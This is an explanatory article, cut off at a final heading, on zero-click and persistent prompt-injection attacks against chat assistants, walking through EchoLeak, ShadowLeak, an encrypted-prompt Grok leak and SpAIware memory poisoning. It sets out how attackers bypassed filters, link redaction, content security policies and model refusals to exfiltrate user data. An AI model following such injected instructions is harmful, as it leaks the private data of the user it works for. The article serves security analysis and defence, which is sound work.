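# Zero-click and persistent attacks on chat assistants, and how to assess their severity

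## What do "zero-click" and "persistent" mean for a chat assistant?

A chat assistant is a product in which a large language model answers a user's questions and can fetch information or operate other software for the user. Examples include ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini and Claude. These assistants can now read email, calendars, shared files and web pages, where strangers can put text. Since 2023, security researchers have shown that such text can make an assistant leak its user's data or mislead its user.

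The terms "zero-click" and "persistent" come from older computer security and describe the most worrying of these attacks. A zero-click attack needs no mistake from the victim, such as opening a bad link. A persistent attack keeps working after the conversation in which it arrived ends. Both terms fit chat assistants less neatly than they fit phones and computers, and researchers do not all use them the same way.

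### How an assistant assembles its context

A language model by itself cannot receive email and retains nothing from earlier conversations. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model assembles one long text, called the context. The model replies by continuing that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's emails. The context usually opens with the vendor's instructions on how the assistant should behave and which tools it may call. Notes about the user from earlier conversations come next, followed by any earlier messages in this conversation and then the request. The model's first output is typically a call to an email tool. The software runs the search, adds the emails it finds to the context and runs the model again, and the model then writes the summary.

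*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Gemini as, roughly, a central model that plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised agents for Gmail, Calendar or Drive, which return their output to it. Workplace assistants do much the same with company documents. The software looks for passages that seem relevant to the question and then inserts them into the prompt, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains.

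A connector is a link that lets the assistant read or act in another service. OpenAI uses the word for its own feature, which joins ChatGPT to services such as Gmail and Microsoft 365, according to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*. Saved memory is the store of notes about the user that the assistant loads into later conversations. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes it as a database for each user that is controlled through ordinary conversation, as when the user asks the assistant to remember a preference and the assistant writes it down. Anything that can influence the conversation can therefore also try to change the notes.

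The model reads all this material as one run of text. David C compares this to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and careless software ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command so that the database can never run the input as a command. Programmers can't make that separation inside a language model, where, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

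*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) illustrates the problem with a similar flaw in the old telephone network. Control signals travelled on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. A new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel, which language models don't have.

Vendors therefore try to add a separation between instructions and data afterwards. They train models to prioritise instructions over instruction-like text in the data, mark outside text as data, and run classifiers to detect attacks. David C agrees that these measures make attacks harder, but he thinks there is a good chance that none of them will ever eliminate the vulnerability the way parameterised queries did for databases.

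### Instructions from a stranger

Suppose that inbox also contains an email from a stranger, with a sentence meant for the assistant among ordinary business prose. Because the user asked for a summary of everything, the software has no obvious reason to hold the email back, and the stranger's sentence enters the same context as the user's request. If the model follows that sentence as if the user had written it, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the assistant reads.

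The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the assistant. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the user as the attacker in a direct injection and the victim in an indirect one. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) adds that the agent may consult the outside source for information but the source has no authority to direct it, and that the attack succeeds when this distinction is lost in the context.

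Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the technique in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one of their mock cases, a user asked about Albert Einstein, and the instructions were hidden in a comment on a Wikipedia page, where an ordinary visitor would not see them. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker still needs only the ability to place content somewhere the agent will look. The target doesn't have to be an elaborate agent, since *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists the web-search feature of an ordinary chatbot among the exposed systems.

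The harm an attacker can do depends on the assistant's capabilities. At the least, the summary may be false. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that when the assistant has tools, an injected instruction can influence which tool the model picks and what values it passes to that tool. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

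Most of the attacks that have made news aim at exfiltration, which means sending the victim's data to the attacker. Brodt and colleagues use a test from the programmer Simon Willison, the "lethal trifecta" of conditions for exfiltration: the assistant reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside. An assistant that only summarizes an inbox already meets the first two, so exfiltration then depends on whether the assistant, or the app that displays its answer, can send something out.

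### Zero clicks, half a click, one click

In phone security, the terms have fairly strict meanings. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, studied an attack that the spyware company NSO Group had sold to its clients. In 2016, NSO's targets had received text messages with links, and the spyware was installed only if they tapped one, which made it a one-click exploit. The later attack that Beer and Groß analysed was zero-click. It came through Apple's iMessage and required only the target's phone number or Apple username. The victim didn't have to do anything, because the phone began processing a malicious image file before it showed the message. Beer and Groß saw no defence for the victim other than not using the device.

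A hostile email to an assistant's user usually works differently, because it does nothing until the assistant reads it. In most demonstrations, the assistant reads it because the user has asked something. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot made public in June 2025, is the best-known attack called zero-click. Reddy and Gujral also call it that, yet their account assumes a victim who "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot", for instance to summarise recent emails. The two official vulnerability records for EchoLeak also list no user interaction, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so whoever filled them in did not count the user's question as interaction.

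Other researchers define zero-click differently. Nassi and colleagues, who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations and emails, called their attacks "1/2-click". The victim has to ask about meetings or mail, which suggests one click, but people do that several times a day, so the requirement barely limits the attack. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, used "0click" for an attack on ChatGPT that requires the victim to upload a file they have received.

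There is a decent argument for not counting the victim's ordinary question as a click. Security advisers can tell people not to open strange links, but they can hardly tell them never to ask their assistant about their email, since that is what the product is for. Nothing looks wrong to the victim when they ask, either. But the need for a question still constrains the attacker. The victim has to make the right request, the search has to pick out the hostile message from everything else in the mailbox, and a person who never uses the assistant is safe in a way that the iPhone owners were not. Attackers can influence what the search finds. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* notes that they may write content so that common queries will often retrieve it.

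Since neither reading is unreasonable, it is more useful to say what the victim does than to argue over the label. Three cases cover the attacks on assistants:

- **No user act.** The assistant reads the hostile content on its own, for example during a scheduled check of new mail. This is the true counterpart of the iMessage attack. It was rare when assistants only answered questions, but *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a class of personal agents that combine long-term memory with work in the background.
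- **An ordinary question.** The user asks for something they would have asked for anyway, and the answer draws in the attacker's text. How ordinary still matters. Nassi and colleagues give separate grades to frequent requests, such as upcoming meetings, and to less frequent ones, such as a list of recent Google Docs.
- **An act that serves the attack.** The user opens the attacker's link, uploads the attacker's file or types a password into a fake page. Zenity Labs' upload belongs here, whatever its name.

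To tell an ordinary question from an act that serves the attack, a workable test is whether the user would have done the same thing without the attacker. CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score, has a comparable scale. CERT/CC's *user interaction* lists its values as None, Passive and Active, but a routine question doesn't fit neatly under either None or Passive.

The same attack can also fall under different cases for different people. Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. With the first setting, a stranger's invitation is already on the calendar when the user next asks the assistant about the week ahead. With the last, the user must first accept the invitation by email.

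### How long the effect lasts

The shortest-lived attacks affect only one reply, for example by making a summary false or leaking some data as the answer appears.

Planted text can also persist for a whole conversation. Earlier turns stay in the context, so the text can keep influencing the model until the user starts a new conversation. MITRE's *Thread* notes that a single thread may span several sittings, and that planted text lasts longer in models with longer contexts. In several of the Gemini demonstrations, the assistant read out the user's calendar as normal, then waited until the user's next message to delete an appointment or, in another run, switch on a boiler. This delay can help the attacker, because the user has little reason to connect the boiler with a meeting invitation.

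The third length covers all of the same user's later conversations, usually through saved memory. Getting false facts or hostile instructions written into that memory is called *memory poisoning*. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could induce ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store invented facts about the user, which an assistant can use after the original content has gone. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia, interviewed in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), says that an assistant may act on such an entry weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. By then the user may have deleted the email that planted the entry.

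Brodt and colleagues use "persistence" more broadly. They also count a hostile email that stays in the mailbox, because a later search may retrieve it again. They call this retrieval-dependent persistence, and they call poisoned memory retrieval-independent. The distinction is sound, but the broad usage makes almost every email attack persistent, including EchoLeak. It seems cleaner to call an email that fires twice a repeated attack and to keep "persistent" for effects that carry over without the assistant reading the email again. Their claim that poisoned memory *guarantees* reactivation is also a little strong. A stored note may be present in every conversation and still fail to change what the model does, because the outcome of a prompt injection is not deterministic, as they acknowledge when they compare prompt injection with other injection attacks.

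Spread to other users is the widest case, and it concerns reach as much as time. Brodt and colleagues cite Morris II, a research worm from March 2024 that made email assistants copy the hostile instructions into outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants could read them. Shared threads are a simpler path. In a Slack channel with an AI agent, one participant's message can change how the agent treats everyone else. Both cases differ somewhat from a poisoned web page that a thousand people's assistants happen to read, because the page's victims don't pass anything on.

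### What a severity judgement has to weigh

Severity also depends on the assistant's permissions and on how many people are exposed. Permissions determine what the attacker gains, and they can differ between two users of the same product if one has connected a work mailbox and a file store while the other uses it to plan holidays. Exposure is the number of people who meet the conditions an attack needs. The attacker's effort barely limits it, since Nassi and colleagues observe that scaling up their attack means sending the same invitation to more people. The main limit is how many people have the product, the connector, the memory feature and the permissive calendar setting all at once.

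An attack can be severe by some of these four considerations and mild by others. An email that leaks one document when its recipient asks for a summary requires almost nothing from the victim, but the attack may end after a single reply. An attack that needs the victim to upload a file is harder to start, but if the file plants a false medical or financial fact in saved memory, the assistant can keep giving bad advice for months.

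## How can an assistant leak data when the user clicks nothing?

An assistant can leak data without a click because other software can open web addresses that the model writes. Data added to the end of an address travels with the request, and the owner of the receiving server can read that data in its log. If an attacker gets an assistant to put private data into an address on the attacker's server, the data leaks when any program opens that address. That program can be the user's browser or a tool running on the vendor's servers.

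### EchoLeak, from the inbox to the attacker

Aim Labs, then the research department of the security start-up Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the researchers found the flaw in January 2025, told Microsoft that month, and published only after Microsoft had dealt with it. They went public on 11 June, the same day that Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The flaw is identified as CVE-2025-32711 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Reddy and Gujral wrote a case study of EchoLeak but did not discover it.

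*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim, which discovered the vulnerability, began its attack on Copilot with an email from outside the organisation. Only an organisation's employees can use its Copilot, but anyone can send email to an employee's mailbox, which Copilot searches along with the employee's stored files, the company's SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

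Microsoft's classifier for "cross-prompt injection attacks", its name for indirect prompt injections, should have kept the hostile email away from the model. It failed because Aim worded the email's instructions as though they were for the recipient and didn't mention an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, since an injection can take any subject, tone or language and good collections of real ones are scarce. More data might not be enough, though, because colleagues and clients constantly send each other emails that ask the reader to look something up and pass it on. A classifier strict enough to block every injection worded this way would also block many ordinary work emails.

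The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something. Many search systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. They convert the question the same way and retrieve the passages with the closest numbers, so a short email on one subject would come up for only a few questions. Aim instead sent a long email that covered several routine workplace subjects, expecting the search system to split it into pieces and file each one separately. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for searching before answering.

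Aim was partly guessing here, because Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works. In the demonstration, questions on various subjects retrieved the email, but Ravia gives no retrieval rate. That omission matters because his claim that the attack works without "specific user behavior" depends on how many different questions would have retrieved the email. None of the safeguards he names applied at this stage, where the search was working as intended by finding a relevant passage in the mailbox.

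Once the email was in the context, the model followed its instructions, picked out sensitive material from whatever else Copilot had gathered there, and wrote that material into a web address. The attacker could get only what was in the context and could not browse the mailbox. Ravia lists the context as the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched from the organisation's files and messages, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The amount exposed therefore depended on what the user had asked, and a question about a planned takeover might have exposed far more than one about holiday policy.

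Microsoft had two more safeguards to stop the data from getting out. The first was link redaction, which removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before the user saw them. Models format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows the same link to be written in more than one form. Microsoft's filter caught the usual form but missed others. This gap alone gave Aim an attack that worked if the user clicked the link. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a short note on Ravia's article, describes this version.

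Aim removed the need for a click by replacing the link with an image. A browser fetches the images on a page automatically, so displaying Copilot's answer would send the request. The redaction filter missed these images just as it had missed the links.

The second safeguard at the exit was the content security policy, a list that a website gives to the browser of the places it may load things from. The attacker's server was not on Microsoft's list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But several of Microsoft's own services were on the list, and Aim searched them for one that would fetch an outside address on request. It found a SharePoint feature that did so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams feature did the same without an invitation. The browser could now contact an approved Microsoft address, and Microsoft's server would pass the request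 on to the attacker with the stolen data inside. The browser enforced the policy correctly, but the policy controls only which servers a browser may contact, not what those servers do next.

Copilot also normally lists the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted a careful reader to a strange email. Aim's instructions got Copilot to omit that email from the list.

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. He also believes that no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack, so customers could only wait for Microsoft's fix. Willison is less impressed than Goldman by the claim that EchoLeak was a first, and calls it an extended variant of exfiltration attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Both descriptions hold up, because Ravia's claim is narrower than the headlines. He writes that earlier attacks needed the user to point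 the chatbot at a malicious document or page, or could extract only very restricted data. EchoLeak had neither limitation, and it affected a product that large companies use.

### What "LLM scope violation" means

Ravia calls the middle of this chain, where the model mixed the stranger's email with private data, an "LLM scope violation". He defines it as occurring when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. It is a kind of indirect prompt injection. An injection that only makes a summary false would not count, because it does not draw on data the attacker has no right to see.

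The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that each program should have only the access it needs. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that runs one with more rights to reach files it could not open itself. The outside email had no right to the company's documents, but the model did and used its access on the email's behalf.

He thinks a separate name is useful because naming specific kinds of flaw has led to targeted defences before. His example is the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Once engineers singled out overflows on the stack, a particular region of memory, they could build "stack canaries", marker values that reveal such an overflow before it does damage. Similarly, a guard for assistants might check whether text from outside the organisation is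 steering what the model does with data from inside, rather than whether an email looks malicious.

Such a guardrail would have addressed the one stage of EchoLeak where Microsoft had no named safeguard, but it is harder to build than the stack canary. An employee may well ask Copilot to answer a client's email using the delivery dates in an internal file. The client's words then legitimately determine which private data the model looks up, and the guardrail has to infer what the employee agreed to. Ravia says Aim, which had a product to sell, has developed a guardrail like this, but he gives no test results.

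### ShadowLeak and the vendor's own servers

EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to send the first request. Radware, another security company, found an attack on ChatGPT that did not involve the browser. It targeted Deep Research, a mode OpenAI launched in February 2025 in which ChatGPT spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect their Gmail account as a source.

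Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that begins much like EchoLeak. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model, which formatting can hide from a human reader. Later the victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails, in Radware's example to gather information about a new employee. The agent reads a genuine message from HR that contains a name and home address. It also reads the attacker's email, then uses its own browsing tool to open the attacker's URL with the name and home address attached.

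At first, the model's training and the software that runs its tools blocked the attack. The agent refused to send personal data to an outside address, even when Radware presented the instruction as a request from the user. It tended to look up a suspicious address in a search engine instead of opening it. Even after Radware got it to open the address, it sometimes left out the personal data.

The final version of Radware's attack falsely assured the model that the task was authorised and asked it to encode the data before sending it. According to Radware, the model did the encoding first, so the layer that carried out the web request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware inferred this from outside the system, partly from the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, but the explanation fits the order in which the attempts failed. The company claims that the final version had a 100% success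 rate in "repeated tests" but does not say how many tests it ran.

ShadowLeak requires some user action, since the third step in Radware's own walkthrough is to wait for the user to give the agent a task. This contradicts a statement carried by CIO Influence, in which Radware's chief technology officer, David Aviv, called ShadowLeak "the quintessential zero-click attack" and said that no user action was required. The user must also have connected Gmail and allowed web search. However, nobody has to open the hostile email, and the user would have made the request anyway, so ShadowLeak belongs with EchoLeak among the attacks that need an ordinary question. People choose Deep Research for particular jobs, so the attacker has fewer opportunities than with an assistant that searches the mailbox for everyday questions.

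Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI through the bug-reporting service Bugcrowd on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September. The researchers published their findings on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

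### Who could notice the leak?

When data leaves through the browser, the request starts on the victim's device. If an employer's security team has software on that device or a gateway for the company's web traffic, it could in principle record the request. Data that leaves from the vendor's servers never crosses the employer's network on its way to the attacker. Radware points out that web gateways, device monitoring and browser policies cannot detect it. The company's equipment can detect only that an employee is using ChatGPT, which the company presumably allows.

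The user also sees few signs of the leak. The agent Radware tested displayed no image or link, didn't ask for confirmation, and continued with the report.

Radware notes that OpenAI limits the addresses from which ChatGPT will load an image, which constrains browser-side attackers. It found no comparable limit on the addresses that the Deep Research agent could open, so an attacker could send the data anywhere.

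EchoLeak was only partly a browser-side leak. The victim's browser contacted a Teams address, and a Microsoft server then passed the data to the attacker's server. A company that checked only which sites its employees' browsers visited would have seen Microsoft. To spot the leak, it would have needed to inspect the full address, which contained both the attacker's server address and the stolen data.

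After a server-side leak, an investigator who knows what to look for could find the hostile email if it is still in the mailbox. The email would prove that someone attempted an attack, but the investigator would need the vendor's records to learn whether any data left, and what data. Radware suggests that employers strip invisible formatting from email before an agent reads it, but considers this far less effective against an agent that an attacker has manipulated. It prefers continuous checks that the agent's actions still match what the user wanted, a service it also sells. An employer would need the vendor's cooperation to apply such checks to an assistant that runs entirely on the vendor's machines.

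ShadowLeak was probably not the first purely server-side leak of sensitive data, though CIO Influence reports that Radware presented it that way. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, has been showing since 2023 how an assistant's code-running tool can leak data through web requests. Radware also says the same pattern would work through other connectors, including Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and GitHub. That seems likely because each feeds outside text to the same agent, but Radware demonstrated it only with Gmail.

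### The Grok leak of August 2026

Adversa AI, a company that tests and sells security for AI systems, published its attack on xAI's Grok on 20 August 2026. The victim asks Grok's web chat to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. Grok decrypts the instructions with its Python tool and follows them, sending the user's data to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contains the data. As in ShadowLeak, the assistant's own browsing tool sends the request.

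Encryption gets a hostile instruction past the filter because the encrypted text looks like random characters, and the filter classifies text without running code to decrypt it. The instruction first becomes readable in the output of Grok's own code-running tool, and nothing checks it again there. People have long used simple codes to get requests past a model's safeguards, but a model can often decode those by itself, whereas it has to use the tool to decrypt strong encryption.

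Adversa also argues that Grok treats the decrypted text as more trustworthy than the same text on a web page, because the text appears to come from Grok's own work. The demonstration is consistent with this claim but does not establish it, because Adversa did not report a comparison with the same instructions placed on a page unencrypted and without the filter. Adversa acknowledges that it is unclear whether a weaker code would also have bypassed Grok's filter.

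Adversa's attack stole the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, along with everything the user had typed in that conversation. Its headline says the attack "leaks chat histories", which suggests more than the demonstration showed. Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), a report in a Russian security magazine, says the researchers did not test whether the attack could reach other conversations or saved memory. A single conversation can still be sensitive, and the one in Adversa's demonstration was about the user's health. The personal details were exposed because xAI had chosen to put them in the context. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* had already described this practice as a way for hidden instructions to target particular users or regions.

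Xakep also reports that Adversa made 20 attempts on the web version of Grok 4.5 Fast from June 2026 onwards and extracted data in about 40% of them. Most of the other attempts failed because Grok made mistakes in the decryption. If that is right, a more capable model might have leaked data more often.

Adversa calls the Grok attack "zero-click" because the user makes an ordinary request and sees no warning, but the user still has to direct Grok to the attacker's page. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) says the attacker persuades the target to have the page examined. If the attacker sent the link, asking for a summary serves the attack, much like opening the link in a browser. If the user found the page on their own and would have wanted a summary anyway, the request is an ordinary question. Ravia's account of EchoLeak uses a stricter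 standard. He distinguished EchoLeak from earlier attacks because they required the user to refer the chatbot to a malicious resource, which the Grok attack also requires.

The leak was also less hidden than ShadowLeak. Adversa's recording shows Grok's work in progress, including the code it ran and the addresses it opened. A user who read and understood all of this might have become suspicious, but few people read such things while waiting for a summary.

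xAI's answer was thin. Adversa reported the attack on 3 June 2026, both directly and through the company's bug-reporting programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and Adversa got no reply when it wrote again on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to a request for comment from the press, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Xakep found no patch, interim protection or CVE number at the end of August. Adversa withheld the working instructions when it published.

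### What the three attacks have in common

All three assistants met the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta in normal use. Adversa's work on Gemini suggests what happens when one condition, a way to send data out, is missing. The same encryption trick got Gemini to write material that its safety rules forbid. But it did not leak the user's data, because Gemini's Python tool cannot access outside websites, Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register.

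The safeguards failed in a similar way. Each judged one item at a time, and the items looked acceptable: an email in ordinary business language, a request to a Microsoft server, a string of encoded characters. Utevsky attributes the failure to filters inspecting individual pieces of text, when the harm comes from what the assistant does after combining them. He suggests that an attacker could split an instruction across several pages that are each meaningless alone, though Adversa has not demonstrated this.

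For that reason Adversa would put the defences around the model. It recommends reading untrusted content in a separate context that has no tools or passwords and returns only structured data. It also recommends asking the user before the assistant contacts a new destination, and recording every tool call, including the actual values sent, because nobody can reconstruct a leak without that record. But a research agent may visit dozens of unfamiliar sites for one report, and a user who has to approve each of them will soon approve them all without looking.

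Fixes that close one route have so far left others open. In the same week as the Grok disclosure, and more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, other researchers got the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox (Ars Technica, *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, 2026). Ars Technica compares such fixes to adding a guardrail at a dangerous bend when the road needs banking.

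None of the three attacks needs persistence, because each can finish while the assistant answers a single request. A new conversation or an empty memory store would not have protected the victim. Deleting the hostile email afterwards only prevents a repeat. A victim who learns of the leak in time can change a leaked password, but they cannot make a contract, a home address or a conversation about their health private again.

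## How does a planted instruction survive into later conversations?

A planted instruction survives if the assistant stores it during one conversation and loads it in a later one. The software adds the stored text to the new conversation's context, often as a fact about the user, without changing the model.

### A write and a later read

*Hidden in Memory* expresses this in two equations. Let *M* be the notes the assistant already holds about the user. Let *U* be the user's input, which consists of a question and any outside material that comes with it, such as a document. A memory writer *W* decides what to keep from the conversation, and afterwards the notes are:

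*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

That is, the old notes plus whatever the writer has added. In a later conversation the user sends a new input, *U′*. A retrieval step *R* selects notes for it, and the model *G* produces the answer *y*:

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

The attacker controls only the document inside *U*. They cannot read the notes and take no part in the later conversation, so they depend on the writer to store the entry, the retrieval step to select it, and the model to act on it. A defence that reliably blocks any one of these steps prevents the attack.

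Assistants differ in how they write memories. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model can save a note by calling a memory tool while it answers. Other systems use a separate program, such as the memory manager Mem0, to process the conversation and select what to keep afterwards. *Hidden in Memory* notes that this delay makes defence harder, because the hostile text is already in the conversation by the time the program runs. ChatGPT also has a process that writes memories in the background, which OpenAI calls "dreaming" and improved in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*).

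Assistants also differ in how they read the notes back. Many systems retrieve only the notes close in meaning to the user's new question. An attacker can therefore word the entry to resemble questions the user is likely to ask, and *Hidden in Memory* used a language model to automate this. ChatGPT's saved memory, as researchers found it in 2024 and 2025, did not require such wording, because the software added the saved notes to OpenAI's own instructions at the start of every conversation, so a planted entry was always in the context.

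That position probably helps the attacker too, because a saved note comes with the material the assistant is supposed to rely on. An email at least enters the context as an email, which gives a well-trained model some reason to distrust it.

### Where an assistant can store it

Saved memory is the best-studied place, but an assistant may load old text from several others.

| Place | When the assistant loads it | What the user can see and delete |
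|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | In every new conversation, unless the user has turned memory off or opened a temporary chat | A list of entries in the settings, which the user can delete one by one |
| Referenced chat history | When something from a past conversation seems relevant | The past conversations themselves, but not everything the assistant has drawn from them |
| Instruction files | Usually at the start of each session | An ordinary text file, if the user knows where it is |
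| Connected documents and calendars | When a search or a tool returns the item | The item itself, though it may belong to someone else |
| Scheduled tasks | Each time the task runs | The task and its instructions |

Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the saved memories it produced, because memories aren't tied to specific conversations, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Turning memory off doesn't delete them either, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*. A user who deletes a suspicious conversation may therefore remove the evidence of the attack while the planted note stays in memory.

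Referenced chat history is a separate ChatGPT feature that draws on past conversations without making a fixed entry for each detail. What it retains can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful, and OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* gives no storage limit for it. A planted detail might therefore fade unnoticed, or it might persist. This is difficult to check because the memory summary shown to users may leave some memories out, according to a reply citing OpenAI's help page in chiemi_baba's user forum thread, *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* If the user turns the feature off, OpenAI schedules what it has remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but the original chats remain.

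Instruction files hold standing directions, such as how to format code or which folder to use, and are more common in coding assistants and personal agents than in ordinary chat. If the assistant has permission to edit the file, an injected instruction could make it add a line, which it would then read at the start of every session as if the user had written it.

Documents and calendars mostly produce what the first section called a repeated attack, because the assistant has to read the hostile item again each time. The owner of a shared document can also change it after the user has looked at it and found nothing wrong.

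A hostile scheduled task would be worse, since it would run without the user asking anything. Since 25 August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to create tasks that start when a Gmail or Slack message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Users can also share a task with someone else, who can review its instructions before running their own copy. Actions that need approval pause until the user reviews them. The attacks described below all wrote to ChatGPT's saved memory and did not use scheduled tasks.

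### SpAIware

Johann Rehberger started testing whether a stranger's text could write to ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024. His Embrace The Red blog post, *ChatGPT*, covers three ways such text can reach the assistant: a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image and a web page.

The document worked easily: ChatGPT saved each item on a list inside it as a separate memory and used those memories in a new conversation. The image also worked. The web page was harder, because ChatGPT read it but refused to call the memory tool. Rehberger still got the memory written a few times by combining the request with another that ChatGPT tended to follow, or by delaying it until a later message. This ruled out his first suspicion, that a security control switched tools off once outside text had entered the conversation. He concluded that OpenAI had probably only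 made the model, or a second model checking it, less likely to allow the tool call.

Planted text could also delete every memory the user had or add dozens of false ones at once, which the equations above don't cover. The user's main warning was a small "Memory updated" notice above the reply, which they could click to see what had changed.

Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that the memories are part of the user's profile, so a stranger who changes them damages the user's stored data and every conversation that draws on it. OpenAI's view is harder to defend when the stored text can be an instruction than it is for that first demonstration, in which ChatGPT treated false information as true but no data reached an attacker.

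In June, Rehberger showed OpenAI that an instruction planted in ChatGPT's memory could leak data from later conversations. He later called the attack SpAIware, and describes it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. When the user asked ChatGPT to look at a hostile website, the site's text made ChatGPT save an instruction to leak data. Every later conversation loaded that instruction, and ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to Rehberger's server in the address of an invisible image, much as Copilot later did in EchoLeak.

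OpenAI had already tried to close this route in ChatGPT. Rehberger reported the problem in April 2023, and that December OpenAI added a check, called url_safe, that determined whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran on the user's device, and OpenAI had added it only to the web version. The iPhone app lacked it, as did the macOS and Android apps when OpenAI released them in 2024. SpAIware worked against the macOS app.

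In September 2024, OpenAI stopped that app from sending data out through images, but websites and documents could still write to memory, as Rehberger made clear in his post. OpenAI had, in effect, accepted the leak as a security problem and left the memory writes alone. That order of priorities was reasonable, since the leak did the immediate damage. But the memory writes had extended the leak from one conversation to all of them, and they remained available to anyone who found another way to get data out.

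Rehberger recommended that an assistant not call tools automatically once outside text is in the conversation, or that it at least show the user what it is about to save and let them refuse. This would work for a model that saves notes as it answers, but less well for a process that writes memories in the background, when the user may no longer be there to refuse.

### False facts and stored instructions

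A false fact affects an answer only when its subject comes up. *Hidden in Memory* gives the example of a marketing page that makes an assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which would influence later shopping advice about drinks.

A stored instruction can affect every reply, whatever the subject. Rehberger's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, on Embrace The Red, gives a simple example in which a single planted memory made ChatGPT answer every question with a notice that it was down for maintenance, even in new conversations, until the user found and deleted the memory. The attack leaked no data and was obvious to the user. SpAIware's instruction also applied to every reply, but it was much harder to notice because ChatGPT went on answering normally.

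An entry's wording doesn't reliably show whether it is a preference or an instruction. The maintenance entry was phrased as something the user liked. *Hidden in Memory* gives another example, a note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, which is worded as a preference but works as an instruction to leak files. A filter that looked only for commands would probably miss both, so it is better to test whether an entry would make the assistant do something it otherwise wouldn't.

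The difference also matters for defence. An instruction to leak data needs a channel to send the data out, so blocking that channel makes the instruction harmless even while it remains in memory. A false note about the user's medication needs no such channel, so it can keep affecting medical answers however well the vendor controls links and images. A filter is also unlikely to recognise the note as false, because only the user knows what they take.

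### Tenable and the browsing model

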